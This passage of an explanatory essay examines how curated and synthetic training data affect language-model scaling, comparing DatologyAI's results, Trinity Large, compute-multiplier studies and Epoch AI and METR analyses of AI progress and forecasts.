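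Curation also made the models' answers shorter, which reduces the cost of running them. In a follow-up, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company found that its model invented fewer details when describing images, but only because it wrote less. Its error rate for a given length of text was about the same as before.

In *DataComp-VLM*, Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) gathered 160 datasets and compared ways of filtering and mixing them to train these models. They found that mixing mattered more than filtering, and that the benefit of using more instruction data grew with scale. Their best mixture beat the leading open dataset by 5.4 points. They didn't evaluate DatologyAI's data, and one of them, Maximilian Böther, also worked on a DatologyAI paper. Their results support Morcos's general view that the choice of data matters a great deal, but also suggest that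 removing poor examples, the focus of his early work, may matter less than balancing different kinds of data.

The company's work on languages follows the same pattern. For *ÜberWeb* (2026), its team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Curating only the English half improved results in the other language by an average of 3.9% relative to the original score, with Bengali the only exception. Curating both halves raised the improvement to 16.9%. This was a harder test than the one against RedPajama, because the comparison data came from DCLM and FineWeb2, two public collections that other researchers had already filtered heavily.

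The team then compared larger models with other developers' models and reported similar or better multilingual results with 4 to 10 times less training compute. In one example, its 3-billion-parameter model beat a 1.2-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI that had used about ten times the training compute. However, the Liquid AI model had trained on 28 trillion tokens, an enormous amount for its size. Morcos has pointed out that developers often accept inefficient training to get a small model that takes little compute to run. Comparing training compute alone therefore makes such models look more wasteful than they are.

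### Trinity Large

The largest test of DatologyAI's data so far is Trinity Large, a language model from the American company Arcee AI. It has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and trained on 17 trillion tokens that DatologyAI curated from public sources. Morcos says the model matches the leading open models GLM-5 and Kimi on many tasks.

He also plotted Trinity Large's error on a multilingual knowledge test against training compute. A line through the results of two smaller models, each trained on a trillion curated tokens, passed close to the result for Trinity Large, which had used about 50 times as much compute. This suggests that developers can use small trial runs to predict how a dataset will perform at full scale. But this is only one prediction on one test, and Trinity Large has a different architecture from the smaller models.

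The line is also relevant to Morcos's claim about exponents. The similar chart in *ÜberWeb* has two logarithmic axes, so a straight line on it represents a power law. If the chart in his talk has the same axes, error on curated data was still following a power law at this scale, not falling exponentially. The power law could be steeper than usual, but showing that would require a second line for the same models trained on uncurated data.

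Arcee had never trained a model before it began working with DatologyAI in mid-2025. According to Morcos, it spent less than $20 million in total on Trinity Large and several other models, including salaries, research and computing. This shows that a small company can build a competitive open model on a modest budget, but not how much of the saving came from the data, because Arcee didn't train a version of Trinity Large on uncurated data for comparison.

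### When the good data runs out

The more tokens a model trains on, the more often strict filtering makes it repeat data. Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. A model that trains on 1 trillion tokens sees each of them once, but a model that trains on 10 trillion sees each ten times, and it learns less from each pass. At some point, it would learn more from a new document of middling quality than from another pass through an excellent one, so developers should filter less strictly for longer training runs.

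Training on the same data twice can work well, as the D4 experiment showed. But Tirumala and colleagues cited a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and others, in which models got worse after more than four passes through a random sample of C4. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* cites the same study and 2024 work by Goyal and colleagues as evidence that repetition brings diminishing returns and overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns. Morcos recommends repeating good data instead of adding poor data, but only up to a threshold, which he did not quantify in his talk.

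Repetition may also have distorted one of the comparisons in *BeyondWeb*. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, and the team repeated it whenever an experiment needed more. Synthetic text made up 40% of the mixture, so the trillion-token run would have required about 15 passes through Cosmopedia. Its low score in that run may be due as much to repetition as to the quality of its text.

Rewriting partly solves the problem, because each new version presents the same facts differently. DatologyAI relies on it heavily. Trinity Large's training data came from a 20-trillion-token collection that includes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

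## Does better data drive AI progress more than scale, and what follows for forecasts?

Morcos also applies his view of data to the whole field. He thinks that people who forecast the cost of AI by extending today's scaling curves are making a mistake. His argument, as he gave it on Infinite Curiosity Pod, has four steps:

1. Scaling laws describe training on randomly sampled data, as if every example were equally useful.
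2. As a random dataset grows, each new example is less likely to teach the model anything. Morcos says this likelihood falls at exactly the rate at which returns fall in the scaling laws.
3. Well-chosen examples can keep teaching the model something new, so it learns much faster.
4. Forecasts that a future model will cost $100 billion or $1 trillion to train are therefore naive, because they extend the slow curve for unselected data.

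The first step fits the original scaling studies better than current models. Developers already filter and mix their data, so a curve drawn through recent models includes the benefit of that curation. The second step follows from the mathematics of the perceptron, but nobody has shown that it explains the slow returns of language models. The third step holds only if the pool of data to choose from keeps growing.

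Even if all three are right, the conclusion about cost depends on whether curation changes the exponent. If curation only makes training ten times as efficient, a model that would have cost $100 billion costs $10 billion, but the next tenfold increase in compute brings the cost back to $100 billion. In that case, the forecast was one step too early but right about where costs were heading.

In the same interview, Morcos said that people give transformers credit that belongs to self-supervised learning. He argued that AI would be in roughly the same place without transformers, but nowhere close without self-supervised learning. He also expected companies to move towards small, specialised models. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time it is used, so a small model is cheaper overall when use is heavy. He thought specialised models would be more reliable too,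 because he blamed general-purpose training for models' tendency to invent facts.

By 2026 Morcos had shifted his emphasis from unsustainable cost to scarce hardware. In his conference talk, he said that prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen about 40% from their low. He also said that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, use eight times as many tokens as other models. He presented better data as a way to get more from compute that developers can't easily buy.

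Neither the interview nor the talk contains a dated forecast of what AI will be able to do. The closest is a prediction that self-supervised learning would spread within five years, and probably sooner, from text to fields such as drug discovery, materials and weather.

### Old models on new data

In September 2026, researchers published a direct test of data's contribution to AI progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which holds web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

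The team trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and measured scaling curves over five budgets of up to 10^19 arithmetic operations. Because losses on different collections aren't comparable, they compared the models by average score on ten benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one.

Over the six years, newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51 times a year, and newer models gave one of 3.7, or 1.24 times a year. Changing both together gave a multiplier of about 15, or 1.57 times a year, which is less than the product of the two separate multipliers, 44.

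This strongly supports one part of Morcos's case. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same huge web crawl, so much of the gain came from extracting and choosing text, not from finding more of it. But the test holds compute fixed, so it compares data with model design, not with scale.

It was also tiny, since Trinity Large used roughly 130,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, by the same formula for counting operations. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot when developers filter out poor text. A large model can absorb more poor text, and strict filtering would force a long training run to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

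The benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which affected how the datasets ranked. The Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, but it might have done better on tests of science or programming. The team didn't test synthetic data or material written by experts, so it may have missed some of the largest recent gains from data.

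The multiplier of 3.7 for models also doesn't count the larger training runs that better model design made possible. Many design advances save little compute in a small run, but they keep training stable across thousands of chips or let long documents fit into memory. Without them, developers could not have scaled up as far as they did.

### Why measured progress looks so much faster

Most estimates of progress in AI software, meaning algorithms and data together, are far higher than 1.57 times a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, collected estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He includes post-training, which follows a model's initial training (pretraining) on huge amounts of text.

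Ho finds his own figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough for that. He considers two explanations.

One is better data, and Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture, which also suggests that better data matters. But Qwen3 trained on much more text, so the improvement isn't all due to quality.

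Ho finds synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, the most persuasive part of this case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the measured progress may come from compute that wasn't counted.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a rougher estimate of data's share. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent model called nanochat matches it for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to faster code and 8 to better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so they show that a large role for data is plausible but don't measure that role.

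Ho's other explanation is that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. His main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and quantity of data, while other innovations added little.

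If this is right, a forecaster can mistake the effect of scale for a series of new ideas. Developers adopted transformers once, and the benefit grew as they bought more compute. Software progress of this kind would slow if compute stopped growing.

The result also counts against two ideas that favour Morcos. The transformer had a steeper curve than the LSTM, so a change of architecture can alter the exponent, an effect Hestness and colleagues did not find in 2017. And an advantage that grows with scale is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI would be in much the same place without transformers. He could reply that the LSTM is only one alternative and that researchers would have found another good architecture. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated the gain a long way, since they trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 operations, a millionth of the scale at which they estimate it.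 They took their figure for data from earlier literature instead of testing it.

Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, but he isn't sure that even the two together account for all the progress. He thinks data explains better than scale why models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

### Putting data into a forecast

Forecasters can combine these gains using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a developer's hardware stays the same and better data multiplies efficiency by 1.51 each year, effective compute after six years is 1.51^6, or about 12 times the starting level, which a forecaster who counted only chips would miss.

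The table compares this with a developer whose training compute grows fourfold each year, a rate assumed here for illustration. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Years | Same compute, better data | Growing compute, same data | Growing compute, better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 64 | 220 |
| 6 | 12 | 4,096 | 49,000 |

On these numbers, scale contributes far more than data. Six years of better data contribute less than two years of compute growth. Data would have to improve efficiency fourfold a year to match scale. That is well above the September experiment's estimate, but it would fit within Ho's range for software as a whole if most software progress came from data. So whether data matters more than scale depends on which estimate is more accurate for the largest models.

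Either way, a forecast that counts only compute will tend to give dates that are too late. Ho's example is a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which originally put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Underestimating software progress may have made that date more than a decade too late.

Smaller developers can also reach a given level sooner. One with a twelfth of a leader's compute would need about six years to match the leader's present model if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.51 a year, but only about 13 months if it grew tenfold a year. Arcee's budget of less than $20 million for Trinity Large and several other models suggests that smaller developers can catch up this way. But the leader can also use better data, so the smaller developer may match last year's model without closing the gap. It also needs access to the methods, which companies have good reason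 to keep secret.

Lower training costs don't necessarily lead to lower spending. A company that can train the same model for a tenth of the price can also spend its old budget on a much better one. Morcos's talk illustrates this, since he described compute becoming scarcer after years of improvements in data and algorithms. His argument is sound as a claim about the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, but it gives much weaker grounds for predicting that nobody will spend $100 billion on a model.

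Gains from data could also slow down. The web is finite, and developers can gain only so much by repeatedly selecting from the same pages. Synthetic data may raise that limit, but the September experiment didn't test by how much.

On the other hand, AI systems could speed up work on data. Much of that work is changing a dataset, training a model on it and measuring the result, which suits automated researchers. Ho notes that progress from better data may depend less on growing compute than progress from innovations whose benefits increase with scale. This matters for whether AI systems that improve their own software could cause very rapid progress without more chips. Ho thinks this is unlikely because he expects compute to limit it, but he doesn't rule it out.

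Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growing compute inflates estimates of progress only slightly. He guesses that companies compare new methods with recent ones, so compute hasn't grown much in between. In his invented example, a year's new algorithms look about 3 times as efficient on a larger training run and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. Only the companies have the data needed to check his guess.

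### A trend that broke

All these calculations assume a steady rate of improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data in which the rate suddenly changed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected a year's progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

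The cause of the jump is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, much of the jump was catching up, and the new rate might not last. The research could have included work on data, but gw doesn't single it out.

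Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from the data mixture, such as how much code to include, though he doesn't attribute the break to it. The mixture could matter a lot here because the test consists of code. If OpenAI had trained its newer models on more code, their loss on this test would have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Raschka also wants to see the results plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better data or algorithms.

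The measurement could explain part of the pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss. That change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which a next-token prediction test doesn't measure.

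As a measure of progress, pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

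Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began using more reinforcement learning. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent reinforcement learning.

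Better pretraining data therefore can't account for most of the progress in those years, at least at OpenAI. But reinforcement learning needs its own data, in the form of tasks and simulated workplaces, and its results depend on what the model has already learned. Morcos described a test by Thomson Reuters, a DatologyAI customer that builds legal models. The company first trained an open model on another 100 billion tokens of mixed legal and general text, then applied its usual post-training. Post-training improved this model almost three times as much as it improved the standard version.
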